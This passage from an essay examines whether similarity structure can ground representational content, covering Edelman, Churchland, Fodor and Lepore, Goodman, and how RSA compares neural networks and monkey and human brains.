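The article appeared in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* with commentaries. The psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Nick Chater were impressed that subjects had recovered such unobvious parameters, but they denied that there is any distal similarity for perception to preserve. They argued that things are alike only in particular respects, and that natural objects, unlike Cutzu and Edelman's shapes, were not made by varying a few parameters. They concluded that the experiment compared the subjects' description of the shapes with the researchers' description, rather than with the world.

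In the worked example, suppose that a zoologist decides that differences in leg length should count 1.3 times as much as before. The sheep is now closer to the llama (4.77) than to the moose (5.30), so the modules' order for these two distances, which was wrong, is now right. But the llama is now closer to the sheep (4.77) than to the goose (5.30), whereas the modules still put it closer to the goose. With the same animals and the same responses, the zoologist's choice of units has changed which similarities the model gets right.

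Edelman (1998), in *Shape representation by Second-order Isomorphism and the Chorus model*, gives two replies. The first is that his mathematics would still hold if the comparison were between two observers. If the mapping from one observer's internal space to the other's is smooth and loses no dimensions, the two spaces will match locally. This saves the theorem but makes it much less significant, because a match between two observers doesn't show whether either of them is right about the world.

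Edelman's second reply defends objective similarity for shape in particular. If you move, turn and resize a plum to fit a lawn mower as closely as possible, a large mismatch remains, but if you fit it to a melon, the mismatch is small. Mathematicians have developed theories of shape on this basis, in which the distance between two shapes is nearly always well defined.

This answers the objection that shape similarity is arbitrary, once someone has decided to ignore size and orientation and has chosen which points on one object correspond to which on another. It doesn't cover similarity of colour, use or kind. It also doesn't directly defend the experiment, because the cross was a pattern in the 70 parameters, and nobody showed that it was also a pattern in these mismatches. The subjects' success still needs explaining, since they could easily have failed to recover the pattern and did worse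 with the scrambled shapes. Their success is evidence that their perception follows the parameters the researchers chose, which is a narrower finding than that perception follows similarity itself.

### Representing a similarity and having similar representations

Edelman describes his theory as "representation of similarity instead of representation by similarity". The phrase conflates a relation between two states with a state that represents similarity. The distance between the model's lists for the sheep and the llama is a relation between two of its states, not a state whose content is that sheep and llamas are alike to a certain degree. The 0.87 from the pig module is a plausible candidate for a state with that kind of content, since it is a single number that varies with likeness to a pig. The model has no such state for the likeness of the sheep to the llama. To use that likeness,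 a system would have to store one list and compare it with the other.

Like O'Brien, the psychologist Cyril Latimer held that representation requires a user as well as a vehicle and a target, whereas isomorphism does not require a user. He thought that Edelman had a good account of isomorphism and should drop the talk of representation. In *Second Order Isomorphism*, Choe (2002) makes the related complaint that the usual reading of Shepard and Chipman's idea treats internal representations as static, and proposes giving them and their relations an active role.

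Edelman replies to Latimer that the user can be the rest of the system. A module's activity represents something if later processes use it that way, and the evidence would be that interfering with the activity changes perception accordingly. He cites an experiment in which researchers injected current near motion-sensitive cells in a monkey's brain and shifted what the animal reported seeing. This is a good reply for the modules. It would also work for the distances between lists if changing only a distance changed which objects an animal treated as alike, but Edelman reports no such test.

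Other commentators objected that perception must represent more than distances, because a distance carries too little information. The neuroscientist Peter Földiák pointed out that a new animal that evoked the responses for both a camel and a leopard might be a spotted grazer or a predator with a hump. Arthur Markman and Takashi Yamauchi noted that people who compare two scenes can list what the scenes have in common and how they differ, which they could not do from a single number. Edelman replied that the model could give some prototypes more weight than others, depending on the task, and that experience with the new animal would soon link it to the right class. To represent parts, he proposed modules that respond to a fragment of an object at a particular place in the visual field, but he admitted that this was still a conjecture.

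### What a prototype module represents

All of this assumes that the pig module is about pigs, which the arrangement of responses can't establish. If an engineer swaps the labels "moose" and "goose", and also "leg" and "neck", the distances between the three prototypes stay the same. The list 0.87, 0.62, 0.45 then describes an animal with a longer neck and shorter legs than the sheep, and it fits the relabelled space just as well.

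Edelman mentions the old worry that a cell tuned to some feature may not "really" detect it, and thinks this matters less once the whole ensemble mirrors the similarities among shapes. The exchange of labels suggests that it matters as much as before. The module represents pigs in particular because someone showed it pigs during training and because pigs now activate it most. These are the causal links that O'Brien wanted to do without. *Neural spaces*, a later paper that defends the geometric approach, comes close to accepting this. It says that the approach can deal with whether representations are true to the world when someone specifies a mechanism that connects the neural space to the world.

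The possibility of error raises the same difficulty. *Anxiety about the internal*, a post on a philosophy blog, argues that similarity among neural responses does not yield content because similarity comes in degrees, whereas content is either correct or incorrect. Edelman could answer that an ordering of similarities can be plainly wrong, as when the responses put the sheep closer to the llama than to the moose. But this ordering is wrong only if the responses are about those animals and the original units for legs and necks are the right ones, and the ordering does not establish either condition.

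## Whether two different networks can share content

Edelman decided in advance what each axis of his model's activation space would measure, with one axis for each prototype. In most networks, training determines what the axes measure, and two networks that learn the same task can end up with different numbers of units, which respond to different things. If the content of a state depends on its position in activation space, it is hard to see how two such networks, or two people, could share any content.

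### Concepts as regions of activation space

In *Neurophilosophy at Work* (2007), the philosopher Paul Churchland defends *state-space semantics*, a theory he had been developing since the 1980s. On this theory, a concept is a region of a network's activation space. Typical examples evoke patterns near a central point, which he calls the prototype, and marginal examples evoke patterns towards the edge. A region's distances from all the other regions determine which concept it is. Two systems therefore share a concept if each has a region in the same position relative to its other regions.

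Churchland gives the example of a face-recognition network that Garrison Cottrell built, with 4,096 inputs and 80 hidden units. After training, women's faces fell in one region of the hidden layer's activation space and men's in another, with similar faces close together. When Cottrell covered a fifth of one woman's photograph with a grey blindfold, the hidden layer still produced a pattern for her whole face, including the eyes. Yet no hidden unit stood for eyes or noses, and each unit responded most strongly to a vague pattern covering the entire image. Churchland concludes that the network's knowledge of faces lies in the distances among its patterns, and that nobody could assemble it from the meanings of individual axes.

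Some psychological findings also support the theory. Laakso and Cottrell (1998) point out in *How Can I Know What You Think?* that it would explain why different people's similarity judgments tend to agree and why people recognise a word faster just after a related one.

### The problem of matching the axes

The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore objected in 1992 that nobody can compare positions in two spaces without first matching their axes. Their *All at Sea in Semantic Space* (1999) restates the problem using a simple space for faces, with axes for features such as nose width. Nearby points correspond to faces that look alike, but no longer do so if nose width is replaced with the weight of the face's owner. Whether two people's face concepts have matching positions thus depends on whether their axes stand for the same properties. This makes the comparison circular, because it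 was meant to answer whether two people's states stand for the same thing.

The axes also need content of their own. Positions in the space can't supply it, because a position has no content until the axes do, and defining the axes by a second space would raise the same problem for that space's axes. Causal links to the world could supply it. But Fodor and Lepore ask why, if a causal link can make an axis stand for redness, a causal link to dogs can't give the concept of a dog its content directly, without any space.

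Any theory that assigns content to single units has trouble explaining how two networks could share content. Kieval (2022), in *Mapping representational mechanisms with deep neural networks*, notes that no two networks, biological or artificial, are the same, so if individual neurons were the vehicles of content, two networks could never share it.

### Correlating the distances

Laakso and Cottrell proposed to ignore the axes. They present the same stimuli to two networks, build a dissimilarity matrix for each hidden layer from straight-line distances, and correlate the two matrices:

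similarity = correlation of *d*_X(*i*, *j*) with *d*_Y(*i*, *j*), over all pairs of stimuli *i* and *j*

Here *d*_X(*i*, *j*) is the distance between network X's patterns for stimuli *i* and *j*. The measure never compares individual units across networks, so the networks can differ in size. Shifting, rotating, reflecting or uniformly enlarging either network's space leaves the score unchanged. RSA is a later form of the same measure. Kriegeskorte, Kiani and Bandettini used it to compare monkey and human brains, and they cite Laakso and Cottrell among the earlier work.

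Laakso and Cottrell's experiments used the colour-naming task that O'Brien and Opie later borrowed, in which a network sorts surface reflectances into five colours. They prepared four versions of the input, which they likened to the sense organs of four species. The decimal version gave the reflectance at twelve wavelengths as numbers between 0 and 1, and the binary version gave the same values in binary digits. The Gaussian version spread each value over five units as a bump of activity. The sequential version gave only the three digits of a sample's number in the data set, which listed its 627 samples colour by colour, starting with the reds. For each version, Laakso and Cottrell trained five networks with three hidden units, each starting from different random weights.

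A second experiment used decimal inputs at all 61 wavelengths, along with a sequential version, and varied the number of hidden units from one to ten. Networks with one or two hidden units failed to learn.

| Networks compared | Correlation of distances |
|---|---|
| Same input version, different starting weights (first experiment) | above 0.87 |
| Decimal, binary and Gaussian versions with one another | above 0.8 |
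| Those three versions with the sequential version | somewhat lower |
| Same input version, three to ten hidden units (second experiment) | 0.93 on average |
| Decimal version with sequential version (second experiment) | about 0.3 |

The networks did more than pass on the arrangement of their inputs. In the second experiment, distances in the hidden layer correlated with distances among the inputs at only 0.23 for the decimal version and 0.33 for the sequential one. The results are good evidence that networks of different sizes can arrive at similar arrangements, which O'Brien and Opie's comparison of weights could not have shown.

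The evidence about different sense organs is weaker. Laakso and Cottrell had expected their input versions to differ from one another, but the decimal and Gaussian inputs correlated at nearly 1, and the binary inputs correlated with both at about 0.6. Only the sequential version amounted to a different sense organ, and the networks that used it agreed less with the others. Laakso and Cottrell attribute the 0.3 correlation to shorter training in the second experiment. They may be right, although the sequential networks trained long enough to agree with one another at 0.93.

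Some of the agreement also comes from both networks sorting the samples correctly. With three hidden units that range from 0 to 1, the activation space is a cube. Suppose that two networks each pack the samples into five tight clusters of equal size and place the clusters at random corners of the cube, so that red may be next to purple in one network and far from it in the other. The expected correlation is still roughly 0.8, because in both networks about a fifth of the pairs are almost no distance apart and the rest are far apart. With ten hidden units, it is nearly 0.9. A score a little above 0.8 therefore shows that two networks group the same samples together, but not necessarily that they place the same colours near each other. Laakso and Cottrell give no such baseline. Their average of 0.93 leaves room for some similarity in how the networks arrange the colours, but less than the number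 suggests.

### Neural spaces and semantic spaces

In 1998 Churchland took Laakso and Cottrell's results as an answer to the challenge. Fodor and Lepore replied that the results answer a different question, because they compare neural spaces, not semantic ones. Each axis of a neural space measures how strongly a neuron fires, while each axis of a semantic space measures how far someone takes a thing to have a certain property. Fodor and Lepore grant for the sake of argument that states of mind are physical, so that two brain states of exactly the same kind have the same content. But it doesn't follow that two states with merely corresponding positions in different brains have the same or even similar content.

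They support this with an example about rocks. One person places things in a space with axes for hardness, colour and weight. Another adds a fourth axis for how alive a thing is, and believes rocks are much more alive than turtles. The first person's space fits inside the second's, and the rock has the same position on the three shared axes, but the two people hardly have the same concept of a rock.

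This counts against Churchland's remark about fitting a smaller space inside a larger one. It is a much weaker objection to the correlation of distances, as a simplified version of the example shows. Suppose Ann places things by hardness and weight, with a rock at (9, 8), a brick at (9, 7) and a turtle at (6, 4). Ben gives the same scores but adds a liveliness score of 8 for the rock, 0 for the brick and 7 for the turtle.

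| Pair | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Rock and brick | 1.00 | 8.06 |
| Rock and turtle | 5.00 | 5.10 |
| Brick and turtle | 4.24 | 8.19 |

For Ben, a rock is now more like a turtle than like a brick. The two columns correlate at −0.62, so the measure detects the disagreement, as Fodor and Lepore say it should. It doesn't determine how much two people can disagree while still sharing a concept. Fodor and Lepore raise this problem too, with the example of one person who locates Nebraska by its distance from Guadalajara and another who has never heard of Guadalajara. Someone who thinks that sharing a concept is a matter of degree can do without a cut-off.

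Fodor and Lepore doubt that degrees of similarity are enough. "Nixon is dead" is true only if Nixon is dead. Being comatose on one's deathbed is similar to being dead, but it doesn't make the sentence true. If meanings in different heads are only similar, two people could say the sentence about the same man at the same moment, and one could be right while the other was wrong. Churchland accepts much of this. He holds that a conceptual framework is a portrayal of the world, often an inaccurate one, and that reference is not the basic kind of meaning.

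### Where the pairing comes from

The comparison of Ann and Ben also assumed that their items were already paired by content. The table sets Ann's rock beside Ben's because both are about rocks, and the calculation could not begin without that pairing. Laakso and Cottrell's measure also needs its points paired in advance, and they state their assumption that each point carries the label of the stimulus that produced it. The philosopher Evan Tiffany objected to this in 1999, and Churchland concedes that the points in the colour networks were paired "by virtue of their being caused by exactly the same external color".

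The labels matter because the distances would be the same if the points were about something else. In the example of the cat, the dog and the lorry, two networks with different activations had the same distances of 3, 4 and 5. Suppose the second network had produced the same three patterns in response to three musical notes instead of the pictures. An experimenter who paired the notes with the pictures in the right order would find a perfect correlation, yet no one would conclude that one of the notes means "cat" to the second network. The experimenter rules this out by knowing what each network was responding to, which is a causal fact about the stimuli that neither list of distances contains.

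Laakso and Cottrell's own data include a less fanciful case. Their sequential networks received only the digits of a sample's place in a list, such as 345, with no information about light. The researchers matched each number to the sample's reflectance. The hidden patterns in these networks could represent colours, or stretches of a list that happens to be in colour order, and the distances between the patterns would be the same either way. If anything makes the patterns about colours, it is the colour names that the networks learned to produce, and those are also outside the hidden layer.

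### Churchland's reply

Churchland answers Tiffany by matching networks without the labels. A network's prototype points form a solid shape with many corners. He proposes aligning the longest edges of two networks' shapes, then rotating one shape until the corners coincide. An irregular shape fits its duplicate in only one way, so the fit determines which points correspond. If the shapes differ, the best available fit pairs similar concepts. If two fits are equally good, neither translation is the correct one, but he expects this to be rare.

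He also has his own score. For each pair of matched edges, he divides the difference between their lengths by the sum, then averages the results and subtracts the average from 1. Triangles with sides 3, 4, 5 and 3, 4, 6 score 0.97. Unlike Laakso and Cottrell's correlation, this score depends on size, so a triangle scores only 0.67 against a copy with sides twice as long.

The reply answers Tiffany's complaint as far as pairing is concerned, but it makes the problem about content worse. A triangle with sides 3, 4 and 5 is irregular, so the procedure would match the cat, the dog and the lorry with the three notes in exactly one way. Churchland's criterion would then count each matched pair as identical in meaning. Accidental matches become less likely as the number of points grows, and a close fit between two shapes with hundreds of corners would be strong evidence that the networks had learned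 about the same things. But that is an inference about where the shapes came from, and sharing a shape isn't what makes the networks' subject matter the same.

Churchland gives the shape a larger role in fixing content. He compares a conceptual framework to the street map in a car's navigation system. Satellites tell the car where it is on the map, but the map would still be a map if the link failed, because its structure mirrors the layout of the streets. The same satellite link could also locate a helicopter on a map of mountain peaks or a city engineer on a map of the sewers. He concludes that causal theories of content are wrong, because they would give all these maps the same meaning.

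This counts against a theory on which the satellites fix the content, but a causal theorist has a better candidate in the sewer map's history. Someone drew the map from information about San Diego's sewers, which is also a causal link. That history also seems necessary for judging the map's accuracy. A map showing a junction that San Diego lacks is a bad map of San Diego, but it may be a perfect map of some other possible city. Churchland says that a map is accurate if a relation-preserving mapping connects it to an external domain, but the map's structure doesn't settle which domain to check.

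Churchland's better argument concerns learning. Socks have no single effect on the senses that sets them apart from mittens, slippers and tea cosies, and no law of nature concerns socks as such. A child can come to respond reliably to socks only by learning how they resemble and differ from many other things. Churchland infers that the causal links Fodor and Lepore rely on can't exist without the structured space they regard as unnecessary. This seems right for most things people recognise. But even if the link requires the structure, the link could still be what makes the resulting state about socks.

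### Shea's account of trained networks

A theory of content can use both activation space and the outside world. Shea (2003), in *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*, keeps Churchland's idea that the vehicles of content belong to activation space, and identifies them with clusters of patterns produced by training. He takes a cluster's content to depend on the network's inputs and outputs and on the circumstances in which the cluster developed. On this approach, a cluster in the colour network is about red because red samples produce it, because it leads to the answer "red", and because training shaped it as the network learned to give that answer. The network given the notes meets none of these conditions for cats, whatever the distances among its patterns.

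The sequential networks remain a difficult case because they had the same outputs and training signal as the networks that received wavelengths, but different inputs. Shea's approach at least makes the dispute depend on facts that someone could examine, rather than on a correlation that is the same whether or not the networks share content.

If clusters are the vehicles and their inputs, outputs and training fix their content, two networks could both represent red and purple even if the clusters were neighbours in one and far apart in the other. The networks would only need to group the samples in the same way, which by itself could give a correlation of about 0.8. Churchland also needs the distances between clusters to be similar, because for him they are part of what each concept means. Shea argues that prototype structure doesn't determine content, even where it exists.

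Shea's account has a narrower scope than Churchland's. Shea extends it from networks trained with correct answers to some that learn without them, and to some systems in real brains, but he says it doesn't cover human concepts or explain how they combine into thoughts. It also gives history a role that many philosophers resist. The usual objection is Swampman, an imaginary exact physical duplicate of a living person, assembled by chance, who seems to think although he has never learned anything. Shea replies that the reasons for attributing content support a role for history, or are at least consistent with one. Similarly, if a random number generator happened to produce exactly the weights of a trained colour network, the two networks would respond identically to every sample and their distances would correlate perfectly, but on Shea's account only the trained one would clearly have states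 about colours.

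## Goodman's objections to resemblance

The trained colour network and its randomly generated double match perfectly, but neither represents the other. The philosopher Nelson Goodman used similar cases, involving portraits, coins and twins, to attack resemblance theories in *Languages of Art* (1968) and *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1970).

Goodman rejected the idea that "A represents B if and only if A appreciably resembles B", a formula that the lecture notes *Theories of Pictorial Representation* take from his *Languages of Art*. He was thinking of pictures, but Blumson (2014), who defends the resemblance theory of pictures in *Resemblance and Representation*, points out that if Goodman's arguments succeed, no kind of representation can rest on resemblance.

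Comparing two networks tests whether the arguments also work against second-order resemblance. Suppose engineers in Paris and Oslo train networks of the same design on the same photographs, starting from different random weights. For the cat, the dog and the lorry in the earlier example, the Paris network's activations are (1, 1), (1, 4) and (5, 1), and the Oslo network's are (6, 2), (3, 2) and (6, 6). The two networks' dissimilarity matrices are therefore identical. Each network may well represent cats, dogs and lorries, but neither represents the other, with which it has never had contact.

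### Direction and duplicates

One of Goodman's arguments compares the logic of the two relations:

1. Everything resembles itself, but hardly anything represents itself.
2. If one thing resembles another, the second also resembles the first. But a portrait can represent the Duke of Wellington, while the Duke doesn't represent his portrait.
3. So one thing can resemble another without representing it.

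This applies equally to second-order resemblance. The Paris matrix matches itself perfectly, and its correlation with the Oslo matrix is the same in either order. These distances do not depend on the order of comparison, although people's similarity judgments sometimes do.

A looser match can be single-valued in only one direction, but that direction does not show which thing represents the other. In the worn fuel gauge, each needle position goes with one fuel level, but one level goes with two positions, so the mapping is single-valued from gauge to fuel. If a row of four lights replaces the needle, each fuel level goes with one number of lit lights, but each number goes with many levels, so the mapping is single-valued from fuel to gauge. In both devices, the gauge represents the fuel.

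A related argument concerns near-duplicates:

1. Two ten-cent coins, a pair of twins, or two prints from one negative resemble each other very closely.
2. Neither member of such a pair represents the other.
3. So even a very high degree of resemblance isn't enough for representation.

The Paris and Oslo networks are near-duplicates of this kind. In *Languages of Art*, Goodman observes that most paintings look more like other paintings than like the things they depict. Similarly, in Laakso and Cottrell's second experiment, real networks with the same input version matched one another far more closely than they matched the inputs. If the closest match decided what a network represents, those networks would represent one another rather than the colours.

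### Resemblance together with use

A resemblance theorist can accept both conclusions and say that resemblance is only part of what representation requires, as O'Brien's three-part account does. Goodman anticipated a simple version of this reply. He imagines a printed page that begins with the phrase "the last seven words on this page" and ends with the same seven words. The first phrase refers to the second and looks just like it, but it isn't a picture of it. So one thing can both resemble and represent another without representing it as a picture does.

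The obvious repair is to require that one thing represent another because the two resemble each other. Blumson agrees that this handles the examples but thinks it is uninformative until someone explains what the resemblance contributes. O'Brien's account, whatever its other difficulties, explains this. On this account, behaviour first settles what a system's states are about, and the resemblance then settles which state stands for which thing.

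This gives the right answer about Paris and Oslo. The Paris network's patterns lead it to label photographs of cats, dogs and lorries, and nothing it does is directed at the Oslo network. A change in use could make one network's patterns represent the other's. Suppose the Oslo network is expensive to run, so the engineers there use the Paris network to predict which photographs the Oslo network is likely to confuse. The Paris patterns now serve as a model of the Oslo patterns, and they become a bad model if someone retrains the Oslo network. Neither matrix changed when the engineers adopted this practice. If they had used the Oslo network to predict the Paris one, the Oslo patterns would have represented the Paris patterns.

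The users in this example are people, who can already represent things, so the example doesn't explain where representation comes from. O'Brien therefore relies on a system's dispositions to behave.

Some resemblance theorists cannot rely on use. *Form and Content in Mental Representation* (Simms, 2004) contrasts the philosopher Robert Cummins with others, such as Dennett, who tie content to use. Cummins holds that content is intrinsic to a representation and does not depend on what a system does with it, and he thinks that resemblance explains this best. Goodman's arguments are a bigger problem for Cummins, because if the form of the Paris patterns alone fixed their content, nothing would make that content concern a cat, a dog and a lorry rather than three patterns in Oslo.

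Goodman also denied that resemblance is necessary for representation. Almost anything can stand for almost anything else, as words do for things they don't resemble. A picture of a unicorn can be more or less realistic even though there is no unicorn for it to resemble. Second-order resemblance accounts for the unicorn picture better than first-order resemblance does, because a system of vehicles can match a domain as a whole even if nothing actual corresponds to some of its positions. A fuel gauge has a position for a level its tank has never reached, and Edelman's model has a place for an animal with a neck shorter than a pig's. Words are harder to explain this way. Simms argues that a mind also needs representations that don't resemble their targets, for instance to capture abstract properties or to keep track of individuals as they change. Resemblance is therefore necessary for, at most,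 some kinds of representation.

### Naming the respects

Goodman's most general argument questions whether similarity is a definite relation at all:

1. Any two things have some property in common, and they have exactly as many in common as any other two things.
2. So calling two things similar conveys nothing definite until someone specifies a respect in which they are similar.
3. Calling two things similar in being red conveys only that both are red.
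4. So once someone has specified the respect, the notion of similarity adds nothing.

The first premise comes from treating a property as a class of things. If the world contained only a cat, a dog and a lorry, the cat and the dog would share two properties, because both would belong to the class of those two and to the class of all three. The cat and the lorry would also share two. In a world of *n* things, every pair shares 2^(*n*−2) classes, so with ten things each pair shares 256.

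Counting only the important properties doesn't help, Goodman argues, because importance depends on who is comparing and why. A pilot cares about the weight of luggage and a passenger about its destination, so they will group the same suitcases differently. In another example, three glasses hold water, hydrochloric acid and water coloured red with vegetable dye. The first two seem more alike because both are colourless, but a thirsty person would group the first with the third.

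The counting argument has less force against second-order resemblance, which compares relations rather than counting shared properties. But someone still has to choose which relations to compare. The table compares the Paris and Oslo networks using two relations, the distance between patterns and the angle between them, measured from the point where both units are at zero.

| Pair | Distance in both networks | Angle in the Paris network | Angle in the Oslo network |
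|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | 3 | 31° | 15° |
| Cat and lorry | 4 | 34° | 27° |
| Dog and lorry | 5 | 65° | 11° |

The networks match perfectly when we measure similarity by distance, but their tables correlate at −0.65 when we measure it by angle. By angle, the dog is most like the cat in Paris but most like the lorry in Oslo. Both are reasonable ways to measure how alike two patterns are, and Edelman's model used angles. So the claim that the networks' states have the same arrangement is incomplete until someone specifies the relation, much as Goodman said of similarity.

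Goodman made a similar point about psychologists' maps of colours and sounds. Middle C is closer in frequency to the D above it than to the C an octave higher, but it isn't obviously more like the D. In Goodman's view, an experiment that orders such qualities creates a measure of similarity rather than simply recording one.

Pairwise comparisons also leave open what a group of things has in common. Goodman describes three discs: one half red and half blue, one half blue and half yellow, and one half yellow and half red. Each pair shares a colour, but no colour belongs to all three. Another three discs could be red and blue, red and yellow, and red and green, so that all of them share red. If a network has one unit for each colour, with the value 1 if the colour is present and 0 if it isn't, every pair of discs within each set is about 1.41 apart. The two dissimilarity matrices are therefore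 identical, and a researcher with only the matrices could not tell which set the network had seen.

### Physical relations as fixed respects

O'Brien and Opie can answer the question of who chooses the relations by pointing out that the physical relations in a structural resemblance hold whether or not anyone names them.

A distinction that Blumson explains supports this answer. On an *abundant* conception of properties, every predicate picks out a property, so a raven and a writing desk share the property of being a raven or a writing desk. On a *sparse* conception, science has to discover which properties there are, and that one is unlikely to be among them. The sparse conception blocks the counting argument, because not every class of things corresponds to a property. Blumson thinks sparse properties raise another problem for pictures, because it is hard to find any that a flat canvas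 shares with its subject. Second-order resemblance avoids this problem because it does not require shared properties.

But there are still too many physical relations. The distances and the angles between patterns are equally physical, and they give different results for Paris and Oslo. The way the rest of the network responds could decide between them. If the next stage first rescales every pattern to the same length, only the angles can make a difference later. If a later unit becomes active whenever a pattern falls within a certain distance of a stored one, distance makes a difference. In each case the physics of the network fixes the respect in which patterns are similar, but through what the network does with them.

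Goodman made a similar point about samples. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Goodman's Aesthetics* (2005) explains that a tailor's swatch is a sample of a cloth's colour and texture but not of its size or shape, because of the system in which tailors use swatches. Unlike tailors, a network's later layers need not follow any convention.

Specifying the respects in which things must resemble each other does not give resemblance a direction. Everything has the same colour as itself, and if one pea matches another in colour, the second matches the first. Blumson concludes that no choice of respects could make resemblance sufficient for representation. Appealing to physical relations makes the hard case worse, if anything, because the Paris and Oslo networks have the same kinds of physical relations among their states, whereas a network and a cat do not.

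### How comparisons select respects

Psychologists had reason to take Goodman seriously, because many of their theories explain learning, memory and categorisation by similarity. In *Respects for Similarity*, Medin, Goldstone and Gentner (1993) accept that similarity is flexible but argue that the process of comparing two things systematically selects the respects in which they are compared.

They showed 24 students pairs of pictures from sets of three and asked them to list what each pair had in common and how it differed. In most sets, one picture was ambiguous. For example, it showed an object with either three or four prongs, depending on whether the viewer counted the last bump. One of the other two pictures clearly had three prongs, and the other clearly had four. Each student saw the ambiguous picture beside only one of them. On average, students described it in a way that fitted its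 partner 15.75 times per set and in a way that conflicted with its partner 4.86 times. In four sets where that picture was not ambiguous, students mostly listed features that set it apart from its partner.

The respects in which people compare things can also depend on the other options available, as the psychologist Amos Tversky found during the Cold War. When people chose the country most similar to Austria from Sweden, Poland and Hungary, 49% picked Sweden and 36% picked Hungary. When Norway replaced Poland, 14% picked Sweden and 60% picked Hungary. Medin and colleagues explain that including Poland made political systems salient, whereas including Norway drew attention to geography.

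Markman and Gentner (1993), in *Structural Alignment during Similarity Comparisons*, tested whether comparing two scenes makes people attend to relations. In one scene a man gives food to a woman, and in the other a woman gives food to a squirrel. People were asked which figure in the second scene goes with the woman in the first. They could choose the other woman, who looks like her, or the squirrel, who also receives food. The results supported the prediction that people who had first rated how similar the scenes were would choose by role more often. People who choose by role match structures, as second-order resemblance requires, without being told which relations to use.

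Medin and colleagues also dispute the claim that similarity adds nothing once someone specifies the respect in which two things are similar. Most similarity judgments combine many properties, and the rule for combining them affects the result. Someone who knows only that two animals are both striped can infer little about one from the other, whereas similarity across many properties suggests that they share others nobody has checked.

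This is a good defence of similarity as a subject for psychology. It helps a theory of content less, because the students could select respects only by seeing the pictures as having prongs, which is already a way of representing them. With Paris and Oslo, a researcher, not either network, makes the comparison and chooses the photographs, the layer and the measure, so the respects in which the two match are partly the researcher's choice. A network could do something like selecting respects if its response to one photograph depended on another it was processing at the same time, but that would again be a fact about how the network uses its states.

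### Degrees of match and conditions of truth

Even if similarity is well defined, it may be the wrong sort of relation, because it comes in degrees and content doesn't. The philosopher Anne Jaap Jacobson raises this objection against RSA in particular in *Anxiety about the internal*. The objection applies to desires as well as beliefs, since only chocolate cake satisfies a desire for chocolate cake.

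Someone could count every match above some cut-off as correct, but it is hard to say where the cut-off should be. Biologists had the same difficulty in the 1960s and 1970s, when some of them hoped computers could classify organisms from measurements alone. According to *Similarity* (2010), a blog post on classification in science, changing the variables changed the groups, and researchers grouped organisms at different levels of similarity. Bacteriologists tended to use 70%, and other biologists used 90%, 95% or even 99%.

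A commenter on Jacobson's post suggested that content may not need a cut-off between true and false. A toddler's blocky toy aeroplane is a less accurate model of a particular aircraft than a hobbyist's detailed kit, but no point between them separates true models from false ones. Both still have accuracy conditions, which are close enough to truth conditions to count as a sort of content. The suggestion seems right, and it also fits maps and gauges, but it leaves out beliefs and desires, which may need a different explanation.

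But accuracy conditions require more than a match. The commenter specified that the model must have a definite target and that rules must determine which of its relations correspond to which relations in the target. He thought a model's purpose could supply both. Resemblance can't supply the target, because then a worse match would make something less of a representation. If a picture represented the Duke of Wellington only to the extent that it resembled him, a bad portrait would represent him less rather than misrepresent him.

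Jacobson replied that "Isomorphism is cheap and plentiful" and that she did not want blades of grass to be accurate about other blades of grass. Her worry is that, if nothing restricts the choice of relations, one can almost always find some mapping between two structures. The commenter's conditions rule out the grass example, since one blade doesn't have the purpose of modelling another. The same conditions apply to the Paris network. If its training and use make its patterns about the things in the photographs, comparing the similarities among the patterns with the similarities among those things measures how accurate the network is. A correlation of 0.9 with the Oslo network would not make it 90% accurate about the Oslo network, because that network isn't its target.

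## How RSA and CKA compare two systems

Goodman argued that anyone who calls two things similar must say in what respect, and this applies to networks and brains too. Researchers who use RSA or CKA do this when they choose a formula, because the formula determines which differences between the two systems lower the score.

### The steps of RSA

The paper that introduced the method, *Representational similarity analysis* (2008), presents it as a way around the matching problem that Laakso and Cottrell also avoided. In brain research, the problem is to pair a model's units with single neurons or with voxels, the small blocks of tissue that a brain scanner measures, each of which contains a great many neurons. RSA does without the pairing:

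1. Choose a set of items, such as photographs, and present them to both systems.
2. Record each system's response to each item as a list of numbers, one per unit, neuron or voxel.
3. For each system, compute the distance between every pair of responses and enter it in a dissimilarity matrix.
4. Correlate the two matrices, using only the entries on one side of the diagonal.
5. Estimate how high the correlation could have been given the noise in the data, and compare the result with that ceiling.

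Common choices for the distance in step 3 are the straight-line distance, its square, and the correlation distance, 1 − *r*, where *r* is the correlation between two responses across the units. Step 4 can use a Pearson correlation, which depends on the sizes of the distances, or a Spearman correlation, which depends only on their rank order.

The usual significance test for a correlation doesn't work here, because it assumes independent data points and every item contributes to many distances. Researchers instead compare the score with scores computed after shuffling the labels, as Cowley and colleagues did.

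### The comparison of monkeys and humans

Kriegeskorte, Mur and colleagues (2008), in *Matching Categorical Object Representations in Inferior Temporal Cortex of Man and Monkey*, applied the method to inferior temporal cortex, a region late in the visual pathway that responds to objects. They showed the same 92 photographs of isolated objects to two monkeys and four people. In the monkeys, they used electrodes to record 674 neurons, one at a time, and took each neuron's average firing rate over a 140-millisecond window as its response. In the people, they used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks neural activity through changes in blood oxygen. They kept the 316 voxels, each about 2 millimetres across, that had responded most strongly to pictures in separate scans.

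The researchers used the correlation distance to compare the responses to each pair of images. The 92 images make 4,186 pairs, and across those pairs the human and monkey distances correlated at 0.49. The two experiments used the same images, but none of the monkey neurons had a known counterpart among the human voxels.

Both species' responses separated animate from inanimate objects, and that division alone could have produced the whole correlation. Kriegeskorte and colleagues therefore recomputed the correlation within categories. It was 0.51 among animate objects and 0.20 among inanimate ones, so the match extends to finer distinctions. It was −0.05 among the 12 human faces and 0.12 among the 12 animal faces, neither reliably different from zero. Twelve images make only 66 pairs, so a modest match could have gone undetected.

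The correlation of 0.49 between species can be compared with the correlation between two regions of the human brain. In the same people, the matrix for inferior temporal cortex correlated at 0.38 with the matrix for early visual cortex, the first stage of visual processing in the cortex. In inferior temporal cortex, a pair with one animate and one inanimate object was on average 36 percentile points further apart than a pair of two animate or two inanimate objects. In early visual cortex, the gap was at most 7 points. Two regions can therefore correlate at 0.38 when only one of them sorts objects strongly by kind. The two species were also measured with very different instruments, which probably lowered the correlation between them.

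### The noise ceiling

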